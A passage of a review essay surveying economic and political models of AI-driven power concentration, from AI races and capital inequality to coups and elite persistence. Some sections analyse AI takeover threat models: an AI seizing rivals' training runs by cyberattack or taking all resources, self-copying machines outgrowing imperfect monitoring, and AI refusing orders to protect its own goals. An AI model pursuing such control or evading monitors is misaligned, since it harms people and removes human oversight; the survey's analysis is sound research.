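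In both cases the unstable parity is a saddle point, as in Zhang and Zhang's model. With the values Sytsma uses to illustrate the flywheel ($-0.2$ for both $\lambda$s, 0.9 for $\beta$ and $\rho$), equal leads in quality and use grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, while a lead in quality combined with an equally large deficit in use shrinks at a rate of 1.1. The balance in the model, though, is one of income and technology, not of military or political power.

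A shortage of chips or electricity slows the flywheel because a bloc cannot use more AI than its hardware can run. The shortage can still favour the leader, which has more income to spend on hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about the model, uses the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to argue that a rival whose greater efficiency lets it match the quality of the leader's AI models can still lag in infrastructure.

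Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. In about half, the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and in about a fifth the system was stable, so the lead would fade. These fractions are not probabilities, because they depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from between $-0.30$ and 0.50, so more than 60 per cent of the simulations assumed self-reinforcing AI research from the start. This group made up 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma acknowledges that no data exist for $\beta$ and $\rho$, and uses the whole range from 0 to 1 for both.

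The simulations of late intervention are more informative, because they compare the same policy in different circumstances. The follower waits until the leader has five times its income, then restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure. A medium-strength restriction prevents a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 68 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 6 per cent of cases with it. The policy can slow the flywheel, but it mostly leaves in place the process by which AI improves AI.

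The model is linear, so a growing gap grows without limit. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The model also omits alliances, and Sytsma leaves open whether a large economic lead would turn into political or military control.

### One dominant AI or many

Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that a world with many competing AI systems is more likely than one ruled by a single system. For one AI to break away by improving itself, its capability must double in much less time than its lead over its closest rival. If both improve exponentially, a system with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its rival when capability doubles every six months, 64 times as capable when it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable when it doubles every week.

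Older arguments for a single dominant AI assumed doubling times of seconds to hours. Millidge considers such short times unlikely because training a successor commonly takes three to six months, and chips and power plants take months or years to build. He also suspects that returns to research diminish, since developers have needed rapidly growing inputs to keep progress steady. That evidence comes mostly from a time when people did the research, so it is a weak guide to what happens when AI does it. Millidge concedes that an AI able to learn continuously without retraining might improve much faster.

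Physical growth could also be faster than Millidge expects. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year could pay for itself in less than six months. If owners reinvested everything, the stock of robots would double at least twice a year. But a six-month lead would still give little more than a twofold advantage if everyone's stock grew at the same steady rate.

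A more capable AI would also have to use its capability to gain control before rivals caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack on rivals' training runs would be the quickest way, so the balance between attack and defence in computer security is very important. Winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long if the lead were only a few months.

The main counter-argument is that no decisive moment is necessary. A larger player can gather more resources and so grow faster until nobody can stop it, as in strategy games such as Civilization. Human empires and companies become harder to coordinate as they grow, but copies of an AI could share information far faster than people can and might not pursue selfish aims. Millidge takes this argument seriously but replies that when people play such games against each other, the weaker players see what is happening and combine against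 the leader. An AI that could beat any one rival might still lose to several at once, so Millidge expects a fairly stable group of powerful AI systems.

Whether a coalition would work depends on how long its members together remain stronger than the leader. In the toy model with $n = 2$, three followers who are each one unit of time behind have a larger combined economy than the leader only until $t = 1.05$, just after they start. If they are a tenth of a unit behind, they stay ahead until about $t = 5.5$, by which time the leader's economy has grown about 20 trillion-fold. A coalition therefore has almost no time to act after a long head start but plenty in a close race, where resource limits would probably slow growth before the leader overtook it.

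### Gans's jungle economy

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) builds on the "jungle economy" of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, where actors take things from each other instead of trading. Gans ranks people by strength from 0 to 1 and adds one AI. Any actor can take everything from a weaker one without losing anything, and the model assumes that actors cannot form coalitions. If the AI is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources, it holds everything in the only equilibrium.

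Gans calls the proof trivial, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. A weaker AI could not take from the strongest people, and an AI with limited wants would not take everything. If people could combine their strength, being stronger than each person individually would not be enough for an AI to take everything.

The next version is less trivial because the AI starts with no strength and has to pay for it. Let $f(s)$ be the resources held by people of strength $s$, and $c(s)$ the cost of reaching that strength. The AI chooses the strength $y$ that maximises what it has left:

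$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

The AI takes everything if the next person's resources always exceed the resources needed to build the extra strength to seize them ($f(s) > c'(s)$ throughout). Suppose resources are spread evenly and total 1. If reaching strength $s$ uses $s^2/3$ in resources, the AI takes everything and has two thirds left. If it uses $s^2$, the AI stops at $y = 0.5$, because further conquest would use more resources than it brought in. The AI must also be able to cover each step with what it has already taken, so it needs a first victim it can rob without spending any resources.

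Gans then argues that such an AI might restrain itself. The argument uses two further assumptions:

- An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with their own specialised goals.
- Gaining power requires a system that specialises in gaining power.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it can become powerful only by switching on a second system whose goal is power. The second system would become stronger than the first, take its resources and use them to get more power. The first AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the second one on. It has the same problem controlling its own creations that people have controlling AI. It can still safely use systems that specialise in research, because these have no power to take anything and, by the same reasoning, would not create a power-seeking system either.

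One objection is that the AI could program its creation to hand the resources over. Gans answers that the new system could never be certain its job was done, so it would keep accumulating power in case it needed more. Gans has no answer to a second objection. If an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, it doesn't need a separate power-seeking system, and the earlier result holds again.

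The self-restraint therefore depends on the control problem remaining unsolved for AI as well as for people. An AI that could reliably pass on its goals to successors, or run copies of itself that shared them, would have no reason to hold back. The argument also does not show that people would hold back. Someone who wants power could build a power-seeking system directly, and if it obeyed, the result would resemble the coups described earlier.

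### Dangerous races

The models so far describe what happens once someone is ahead, but two models from 2026 describe how competitors behave while they are still trying to get ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe.

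If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous if it is above.

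*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. The prospect of decisive new weapons and the option to strike first make the outcome worse. Repeated play does too, which is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish each other later. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

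In Root's basic game, both countries carry out sabotage. This differs from the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope that the threat of sabotage will deter bids for dominance, so that nobody has to carry it out.

Neither model predicts one lasting winner. The model of the firms' race assumes that being first is very valuable, so it explains why firms that believe in such a prize would race, but it is not evidence that the prize exists or would last. Root's basic game ends in mutual sabotage, which lowers growth but could keep the two countries level.

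The firms' model creates a dilemma for anyone worried about both catastrophe and concentrated power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging competitors can reduce the risk of catastrophe, but mergers would also leave fewer firms in control of AGI. Millidge points out that a closer race gives the winner less time to seize control, so someone who fears a single ruler more than an accident has a reason to keep racing. A binding commitment by one firm to go more slowly might avoid part of this dilemma, because in the model its competitors slow down too and no firm has to leave the market.

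## Economic models: ownership, market structure and AI as a market participant

How valuable it is to be first in an AI race, and to whom, depends on what AI does to incomes, ownership and competition. Writers on AI and power often run three possible changes together:

- Income shifts from labour to capital, so owners of machines, buildings and software receive more of total income and workers less.
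- Ownership of capital becomes more unequal.
- One firm comes to dominate a market.

Suppose ten people earn equal wages, and one of them owns 55 per cent of all capital while the other nine own 5 per cent each. The table compares this starting point with three alternatives:

| Case | Capital's share of income (%) | Richest person's share of capital (%) | Richest person's share of income (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
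| Starting point | 40 | 55 | 28 |
| Labour loses its value | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Ownership becomes more unequal | 40 | 82 | 39 |
| Labour loses its value, everyone owns the same | 100 | 10 | 10 |

A large owner's share of income rises when labour loses its value, even if nobody's share of capital changes. But in the last row, all income goes to capital and everyone's income is still equal. None of these figures depends on market dominance, since all ten people could own equal parts of a monopoly, or one person could own ten competing firms.

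Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine the first two changes in one framework. They hold inequality within each type of income constant and still expect total inequality to rise, because income shifts from human work, where it is spread fairly evenly, to capital, where it is not. The difference is large in the US, for which Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) gives Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public companies, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything).

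Growiec and colleagues expect that once software can do all essential mental work, the hardware it runs on will become the scarce input. The share of income going to computing power, robots and other physical capital would then approach 100 per cent, so the main beneficiaries would be the owners of hardware, not of AI models.

### An index that assumes its result

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, warns that AGI could concentrate wealth in a small elite. The paper's "power shift" index measures the share of total income that goes to AGI labour and AGI capital. In the first of ten models, which uses the common Cobb–Douglas production function, the index works out as

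$$S = \frac{\beta + \delta}{\alpha + \beta + \gamma + \delta}.$$

Here $\beta$ and $\delta$ measure how strongly output responds to AGI labour and AGI capital, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ do the same for human labour and human-owned capital. The amount of AGI does not appear in the index, so even a millionfold increase would not change it. In the simulations, the index rises from 41 to 63 per cent only because Stiefenhofer raises $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.85 and $\delta$ from 0.35 to 0.75, while keeping $\alpha$ at 0.55 and $\gamma$ at 0.4.

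Some of the other models limit the shift, for instance by requiring human and AGI labour in fixed proportions. But none of the ten contains people or firms that own different amounts of capital, so the index cannot show whether AGI has few or many owners. Stiefenhofer adds that a small elite benefits if ownership is concentrated, but this assumes concentration instead of deriving it.

### When capital can replace labour

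As capital accumulates, its owners' share of income can rise or fall, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. The share rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, because extra machines then soon lack workers to run them and returns drop quickly. Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income and capital per worker rises tenfold. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, capital's share falls to about 6 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to about 68 per cent if it is 2.

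The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were complements, so saving by the rich lowered returns on capital and raised wages, which kept inequality in check. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which supports an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1 for the US economy. They expect saving to stop limiting inequality in this way once robots and AI can produce a close substitute for everything people make.

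### How fortunes diverge

Even then, wealth need not keep diverging. Trammell and Patel say income inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and avoided shocks. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would rise further if some people persistently saved more or earned higher returns.

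For people who live entirely off capital, a fortune grows at the rate

$$g = s\,r,$$

where $s$ is the fraction of income they save and $r$ is their return. Suppose one group starts with 10 per cent of all capital, earns 10 per cent a year and saves 80 per cent of it, so its wealth grows by 8 per cent a year. Everyone else earns 8 per cent and saves half, so their wealth grows by 4 per cent. After a century the first group owns about 83 per cent. Today wages allow people with little capital to start saving, and the group's own accumulation would push down returns. Full automation would remove both of these brakes.

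Trammell and Patel give several reasons why large investors earn higher returns, including that they can spread the cost of good advice over more money and can buy into private companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, mainly because outsiders find it hard to value proprietary technology. Founders and early employees still receive part of the new fortunes, which limits how much existing wealth-holders can capture, but this would end if AI systems founded the companies. AI could also narrow the gap in returns by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

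*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) likewise produces a few very large fortunes from lasting differences in returns. Because such differences exist in real data, the paper argues that its concentration result follows from the mechanism, not from a modelling choice. This is only partly true, because the model assumes the unequal returns even though it does not impose the final distribution, and the data on returns come from an economy in which people still work.

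Similar reasoning applies between countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up because imported equipment made their underused labour more productive. If labour stops being scarce, national incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with.

### Two objections

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. Unless machines replace people perfectly at everything, a share of 100 per cent requires capital to grow forever. The return on one more machine must then always exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year as better versions appear. If savers also want 3 per cent, new investment must return more than 33 per cent a year, however much capital already exists. Otherwise accumulation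 stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

This is a strong objection to the claim about income shares, but it has little bearing on ownership. Albrecht uses capital's share of income as a stand-in for inequality, which he calls a big assumption, and his baseline assumes that all savers are equally patient. If some are more patient than others, they can keep buying assets from the less patient even after total capital stops growing.

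Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will own the capital and property rights will hold at any scale. If AI systems can own property, the growth formula favours them, since they could reinvest nearly everything and would probably invest better than people. In the accounting of Growiec and colleagues, income that goes to autonomous AI affects a country's inhabitants in the same way as income that goes to foreigners.

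### What redistribution changes

A basic income paid for by taxes on wages would lose its funding as wages shrank. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at capital, including computing power and robots, would reduce inequality for long. The government could tax capital to pay for a basic income, or give everyone capital directly, a policy they call universal basic capital.

One-off grants of capital change where people start but not how fast their wealth grows. In the example above, halving the first group's wealth relative to everyone else's would set the divergence back by only 18 years. If saving did not change, any of the following would stop it:

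- a yearly tax of about 3.7 per cent on the group's wealth;
- an inheritance tax of about 68 per cent every 30 years;
- dividing fortunes among heirs, if the group had about three times as many children per generation as everyone else.

Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they did not live long enough to spend, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would. But inheritance taxes collect little if owners stop dying, which Mowshowitz expects in such a future. Gifts do not necessarily disperse wealth either. A gift to one's children keeps it in the family, and a foundation that spends slowly can accumulate wealth. US law generally requires foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if their returns were many times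 that rate.

Wide share ownership helps if people own the assets that AI makes more productive. But 42 per cent of Americans own no shares, and the poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money so that they earn the same returns as large investors. This could equalise income but not power, because the pool's managers might still vote its shares.

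Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. But if larger investors earn higher returns, ownership would still end up completely concentrated. Such a tax could satisfy someone who cares about living standards but not someone who worries about wealth turning into political power.

Albrecht warns that taxing capital can hurt workers. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax on returns means investments must earn 10 per cent before tax. Firms then use less capital and wages fall. The fall in wages matters most while people still live off them, and spending the revenue on workers could offset some of the loss. An international agreement would stop owners from moving capital to avoid the tax, but not from saving less.

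Moving capital also gets easier as growth speeds up. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. According to Trammell and Patel, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if returns are 5 per cent, and in less than a year if they are 100 per cent.

### Why one firm might supply most AI

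*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) studies the market for large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. Training a foundation model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $1 to serve. One firm with 100 million customers has an average cost of $11 per customer. If ten firms each train a model and split those customers equally, the average cost rises to $101. A market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several is called a natural monopoly.

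Vipra and Korinek find that the most capable models tend towards this condition. There are also some economies of scope, since one company can produce models for several uses more cheaply than separate companies could. Newcomers need scarce chips, data and skilled staff. Vipra and Korinek argue that there are significant barriers to entry for the most advanced models, contrary to a Google engineer's claim about the industry in a leaked 2023 memo.

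A sole supplier's power is still limited if the market is contestable, meaning that rivals can enter when prices rise well above costs. In the example, a monopolist that charged $30 could lose its customers to a newcomer that charged $29. This threat works only if the newcomer can get chips, data and staff, and customers can switch. Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to watch for predatory pricing and for market leaders that extend their control to products built on their models.

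Training costs weaken the threat because the newcomer has to pay them before it wins any customers. The incumbent could then cut its price to $2, which still covers the $1 cost of serving each customer, and the newcomer would probably never recover its $1 billion. Investors who foresee this may not fund a newcomer.

Competition from slightly worse models may be a more reliable limit on the leader's power. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition behind the frontier, partly from open models. Suppose the best model is worth $40 a month to a customer, and an older one is worth $35 but sells for $2. The leader can then charge at most $7, even if nobody else can match its model. Its power depends more on the gap in quality than on its market share. Goldstein and Salib's view that markets wear down early leads holds only if this gap stays small or new firms can still enter.

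*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues that concentration in information markets has no natural limit. Because anyone can copy information cheaply, competition pushes its price towards zero, so only actors large enough to control or exploit it can profit. The paper also holds that any merger creates an actor more powerful than the merged parties combined, which in the extreme leaves a single actor in a "capital singularity". This assumes that the gains from merging never run out, but the paper does not model when they might. To counter concentration, it proposes that journalists, researchers and other producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies.

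### When competition spreads self-serving machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models AI systems as machines that use electricity to produce goods for people and copies of themselves. Each machine's software determines how its output is divided between the two, and copies inherit that software. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it, but they cannot rewrite its code.

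A market equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand. It is evolutionarily stable, in much the same sense as in Mohseni's model, if a few machines with altered code, too few to affect prices, cannot outgrow the others. In the efficient equilibrium, each machine makes one copy to replace itself and devotes the rest of its output to people. If total output is 1.5 units per machine, an altered machine that makes 1.2 copies leaves people 0.3 units instead of 0.5. If nothing stops it, it has about six descendants after ten generations.

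What happens next depends on what buyers know about the software:

- If they know it perfectly, the market can contain such machines. When machines that copy themselves too much sell for nothing, firms have no reason to power the extra copying. But this requires the right prices. If all machines sell for the same price, the altered ones spread even though everyone can recognise them.
- If buyers know nothing about it, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, so altered machines spread. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce nothing but machines and people consume nothing.
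- If buyers see only an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine's producer made, the stable outcome is the same, however precise the measure.

The last result holds because very small deviations are hard to detect. Suppose measurement errors never exceed 10 per cent and become steadily rarer towards that limit. Firms scrap every machine whose reading is too high for an ordinary machine. They therefore scrap 12.5 per cent of the machines that make 5 per cent too many copies, and this type dies out. They scrap only 0.5 per cent of the machines that make 1 per cent too many, so the number of these machines grows by about 0.5 per cent per generation.

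The theorem does not cover how fast the altered machines spread. At that rate, they take about 140 generations to double in number. If errors never exceeded 1 per cent, even the fastest-growing deviation would take about 14,000 generations. Better monitoring can greatly delay the problem, though it cannot make the efficient equilibrium stable.

The result also depends on large errors being rare. If every error up to 10 per cent were equally likely, the same scrapping rule would eliminate all machines that copied themselves too much. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient equilibrium is unstable and the catastrophic one is stable, but they do not model the path from the first to the second.

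Selection reshapes this economy without anyone seeking power. It is less clear whether power becomes concentrated, because many machines take over, and although they share the same code, they count as one dominant actor only if they act together.

### When strong agents stop buying from weak ones

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models people and AI systems as traders in an economy with a fixed amount of money. Each agent always spends the same fractions of its money on itself and on each of the others. It chooses these fractions to maximise its long-run satisfaction, however long that takes to arrive.

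With two agents, trade requires that each gets at least twice as much from a dollar spent on the other as from a dollar spent on itself. If they spend everything on each other, each holds half the money on average. If one then switches to supplying itself while the other keeps buying from it, it eventually holds all the money, and so has twice as much to spend. Even when trade meets this condition, not trading is also an equilibrium, because an agent that buys from one that never buys back runs out of money.

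The main theorem about unequal agents concerns two strong AI agents and two weak human ones. It assumes that every buyer gets more per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. In every equilibrium, the two groups then stop trading with each other, which is the sense in which superintelligence may be "useless" to people. A strong agent does better by spending on itself, because it gets more per dollar and keeps the money. A weak agent that kept buying from the strong ones would eventually run out of money, so it stops too.

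The theorem leaves out the usual reason unequal partners trade, which is that the weaker one can lower its price. Suppose an AI writes ten reports an hour and a person writes one. If an hour of the person's work costs a twentieth as much as an hour of the AI's, the person supplies twice as many reports per dollar. Cai and colleagues fix what each buyer gets per dollar, so weak agents cannot attract buyers by charging less.

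The result is also separation rather than concentration. No money passes between the groups, so the weak agents keep what they have and can trade with each other as before. But the model contains no resources that both groups need, such as the electricity in Ely and Szentes's economy. It therefore leaves out the risk, raised by Kulveit and colleagues, that AI systems outbid people for such resources.

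## Political models: when rulers need fewer people

Taxing capital or giving everyone shares requires a willing government. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why a rich elite that controls a state would share income or power. The elite makes concessions when the poor could revolt, and gives them the vote when they would not trust a promise of money. The theory does not mention AI, but it implies that elites will share less if AI makes revolts easier to defeat.

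### The revolution constraint

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, presents a simple version. The elite receives a share $\theta$ of all income, and the citizens receive the rest. In some periods the citizens manage to organise and can revolt, while in others they cannot. A revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys a fraction $\mu$ of the economy. The citizens then share the remaining $1-\mu$, which is more than their present $1-\theta$ if

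$$\theta > \mu.$$

Under the revolution constraint, the elite can ignore the citizens as long as a revolt would destroy a larger share of the economy than the elite takes.

If the constraint binds, the elite can offer transfers. But it has little reason to continue them once the citizens can no longer organise, and the citizens know this. Extending the vote is more credible because it gives the citizens, who are the majority, lasting power to set taxes, even in calm periods.

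For example, suppose the elite is a tenth of the population and takes 55 per cent of income. A revolt would destroy 45 per cent of the economy and is possible in half of all periods. Each period counts for 80 per cent as much as the one before, and a tax at rate $\tau$ wastes $\tau^2/2$ of total income. Averaged over time, the citizens' combined income is 45 per cent of the present total if the elite concedes nothing, at most 51.75 per cent if the elite pays transfers whenever a revolt is possible, and 56.25 per cent if the citizens get the vote. A revolt would give them 55 per cent, so of these three options only the vote prevents one.

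### When revolt no longer pays

Automated policing could change this. The following extension drops the assumption that revolts always succeed, and assumes that citizens who fail end up with nothing:

| Chance that a revolt succeeds (%) | Citizens' expected income from revolt (% of present total) | Smallest concession that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | The vote |
| 90 | 49.5 | Temporary transfers |
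| 80 | 44 | None |

A fairly small drop in the chance of success is enough to move the elite from sharing power to sharing nothing, even though its attitude to the citizens is the same in all three rows.

AI could also make it cheaper to prevent a revolt. In Acemoglu's model, the elite can repress the citizens at a cost to everyone's income. Democracy would take 43 per cent of the elite's income in every period of the example, whereas repression is necessary only when the citizens can organise. The elite therefore prefers repression unless it costs more than about 72 per cent of income in those periods. If automation cut the cost from 80 to 20 per cent, the citizens would no longer get the vote, even though a revolt would still succeed if it began.

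If automated production raised the elite's share of income to 82 per cent, citizens would have more reason to revolt, since they would have only 18 per cent to lose. To remove the threat, policing would have to cut a revolt's chance of success below about 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent before. This stronger motive would not bring democracy, because high taxes are wasteful and the vote would give citizens only 46.8 per cent, less than the 55 per cent from a revolt that was certain to succeed. The elite would have to repress them or lose everything. Acemoglu concludes more generally that democracy emerges at intermediate levels of inequality. Owners could also deter revolt by making their machines useless to anyone who seized them, which would raise $\mu$.

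The model represents the difficulty of organising only as chance. Before people who might lose their jobs to AI can organise, they have to recognise that they have a common interest. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely, and suggests this may be why public opinion has not settled.

The theory also begins with people who lack the vote, but most people worried about AI and democracy live in countries with universal suffrage. There, an elite that wants to end redistribution needs a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson expect coups when inequality makes democratic taxes high and when a recession reduces the income lost to disruption. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912 but had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. AI could make coups more likely by raising inequality and making them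 easier to carry out.

How much AI matters also depends on whether fear of revolt is the right explanation for democracy. Most extensions of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America came amid unrest, which fits the theory. Acemoglu mentions two rival explanations. Lizzeri and Persico argue that a wider franchise can benefit the elite by reducing clientelism, the exchange of state favours for political support. Galor and Moav suggest that elites profited from giving the vote to a population whose education they needed. AI would undermine Galor and Moav's reason for democracy, but it is not clear that it would undermine Lizzeri and Persico's.

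### How many supporters a ruler needs

Rulers can also fall because their supporters desert them. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow developed in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from this threat. (The race model in an earlier section is by a different Bueno de Mesquita.) The selectorate is everyone with a recognised say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. It may be close to half the voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

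A ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and courts. Private rewards become expensive when many people need them. Suppose the benefit of public goods to each person rises with the logarithm of spending. The level of public spending that is best for coalition members is then proportional to the coalition's size. If a ruler with a coalition of 100,000 spends half the budget on public goods, the same ruler with a coalition of 1,000 would spend 0.5 per cent. Each member of the smaller coalition would receive about 200 times as much in private rewards.

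If AI replaced most soldiers, police and tax officials, the ruler would need fewer people. The theory gives a reason to expect that the ruler would then provide less for everyone else, even without a revolt or any change in the ruler's character.

However, a smaller coalition does not always make a ruler safer. Members stay loyal because they may be left out of the next coalition if they desert. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from a million people, each supporter has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of a place under a successor, so they will accept modest rewards to keep their place. If a ruler needs ten people and only 20 have the necessary skills or access, the chance is one in two, so those ten can demand a great deal and a rival can tempt them away.

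### Who controls the AI?

In most autocracies, power rests on control of the army and police. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, points out that this control depends on soldiers' loyalty to their commanders and on the rewards a leader can credibly promise. An automated army would need fewer soldiers, but someone would still have to train the systems, update them and decide whose orders they accept. Carvalho therefore asks who controls the people who control the AI.

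If many technicians could do these jobs and none could change the system alone, the ruler could replace anyone disloyal. If only a handful of people held the access codes, they would be the new winning coalition and could stage a coup. A ruler who held the codes personally would still have to trust someone else's word that the system worked as intended, unless the ruler could verify this alone.

An AI system that could refuse orders would in practice also be part of the coalition, though a ruler might not be able to win its support with money and jobs. Refusals of illegal orders would hinder a coup, but refusals that protected the developer or the AI's own goals would move power to a different actor without dispersing it. The number of people a ruler needs can therefore fall much faster than the number of actors who can block the ruler.

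### Buying back what voters gained

Elites can also respond to democracy by buying influence within it. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes formal power, such as the right to vote, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. In their model, elite members spend money on informal power. Citizens' power varies by chance and is higher in a democracy. Whichever side is stronger chooses the current economic rules and the next political regime.

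If spending is equally effective in both regimes, each elite member spends more in a democracy by

$$\frac{\eta}{\phi M}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the extra power that democracy gives citizens, $\phi$ is the power that a unit of spending buys, and $M$ is the number of elite members. If $\eta = 10$, $\phi = 1$ and $M = 20$, each elite member spends 0.5 more in a democracy than in a dictatorship. The extra spending cancels the citizens' advantage, so the elite wins equally often in both regimes. This happens because members keep spending until the last unit is only just worth its cost, and winning is worth the same to them in either regime.

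Concentrated ownership makes this worse. Each member pays for influence that benefits the whole elite, so members of a large elite tend to leave the spending to others. If 10 owners replace 100, each receives a tenth of the elite's gains instead of a hundredth, so each has ten times as much reason to pay. AI could also raise $\phi$ if it made lobbying or propaganda more effective.

The cancellation is only partial if money buys less power in a democracy, which limits on political spending might ensure. If democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, the elite may stop trying to offset it, and democracy can become permanent. But a smaller advantage can backfire, because the elite then has more to lose from future democratic governments and spends more to prevent them. Sometimes the same conditions can support either permanent democracy or elite influence, and the outcome depends on expectations.

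The main historical example is the American South, where plantations with low-paid, uneducated workers persisted after slavery was abolished and former slaves gained the vote. Landowners and their allies kept control through intimidation, violence and restrictions on movement. Acemoglu's lectures add a recent case from rural Maharashtra in India. Elections there are largely free, but in villages where landowners from the leading caste dominate, wages are lower even though the land is more productive.

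These cases show that power can persist through a change in formal rules, but they do not show that it grows. In the 2008 model, winning gives the elite a fixed gain in each period, and past gains do not make later influence easier to obtain. The model therefore explains why a reform may fail, but not why a small lead would become a large one.

Zingales describes the missing feedback in words, as a "Medici vicious circle" in which money buys political power, which then brings in more money. Firms with market power have more to spend on politics and more to fear from it, since governments may regulate them or seize their profits. They can also make more credible promises, because a regulator has more reason to please a future employer that will dominate its industry for decades than one that may soon go bankrupt. A lasting lead in AI could therefore bring a company political influence even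 if it spent little. Google spent only $16 million on lobbying in 2014, against revenue of $80 billion.

The East India Company shows how long such a circle can last. It received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600 and kept at least part of it for 233 years, with the help of bribes, lobbying and a £3.2 million loan to the British Treasury. But the feedback grows without limit only if each extra dollar of profit buys political favours worth at least another dollar. If it buys favours worth 50 cents, and the firm uses those gains in the same way, an initial dollar grows to $2 and stops. Zingales does not estimate how much each dollar brings in.

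He does say that it depends on the source of political power, the media, the independence of courts and prosecutors, campaign finance and the prevailing ideology. The United States weakened the circle once before by banning direct corporate contributions to federal candidates in 1907, strengthening antitrust law in 1914, and breaking up large banks and corporate pyramids in the 1930s. These reforms took about four decades, so similar measures might come too late if AI companies gained influence much faster than railways and oil companies did.

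Zingales wants firms to keep some influence. Without strong owners to defend property rights, a government could seize whatever it liked, so weakening companies might concentrate power in the state instead.

### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho combines the falling threat of revolt with the circle of wealth and influence, but formally models neither. The essay's mathematics is about measuring control. In one example, an investor buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a right to only about 30 per cent of their profits. The example shows why regulators should look at control as well as market shares, but it doesn't show that AI will concentrate either of them.

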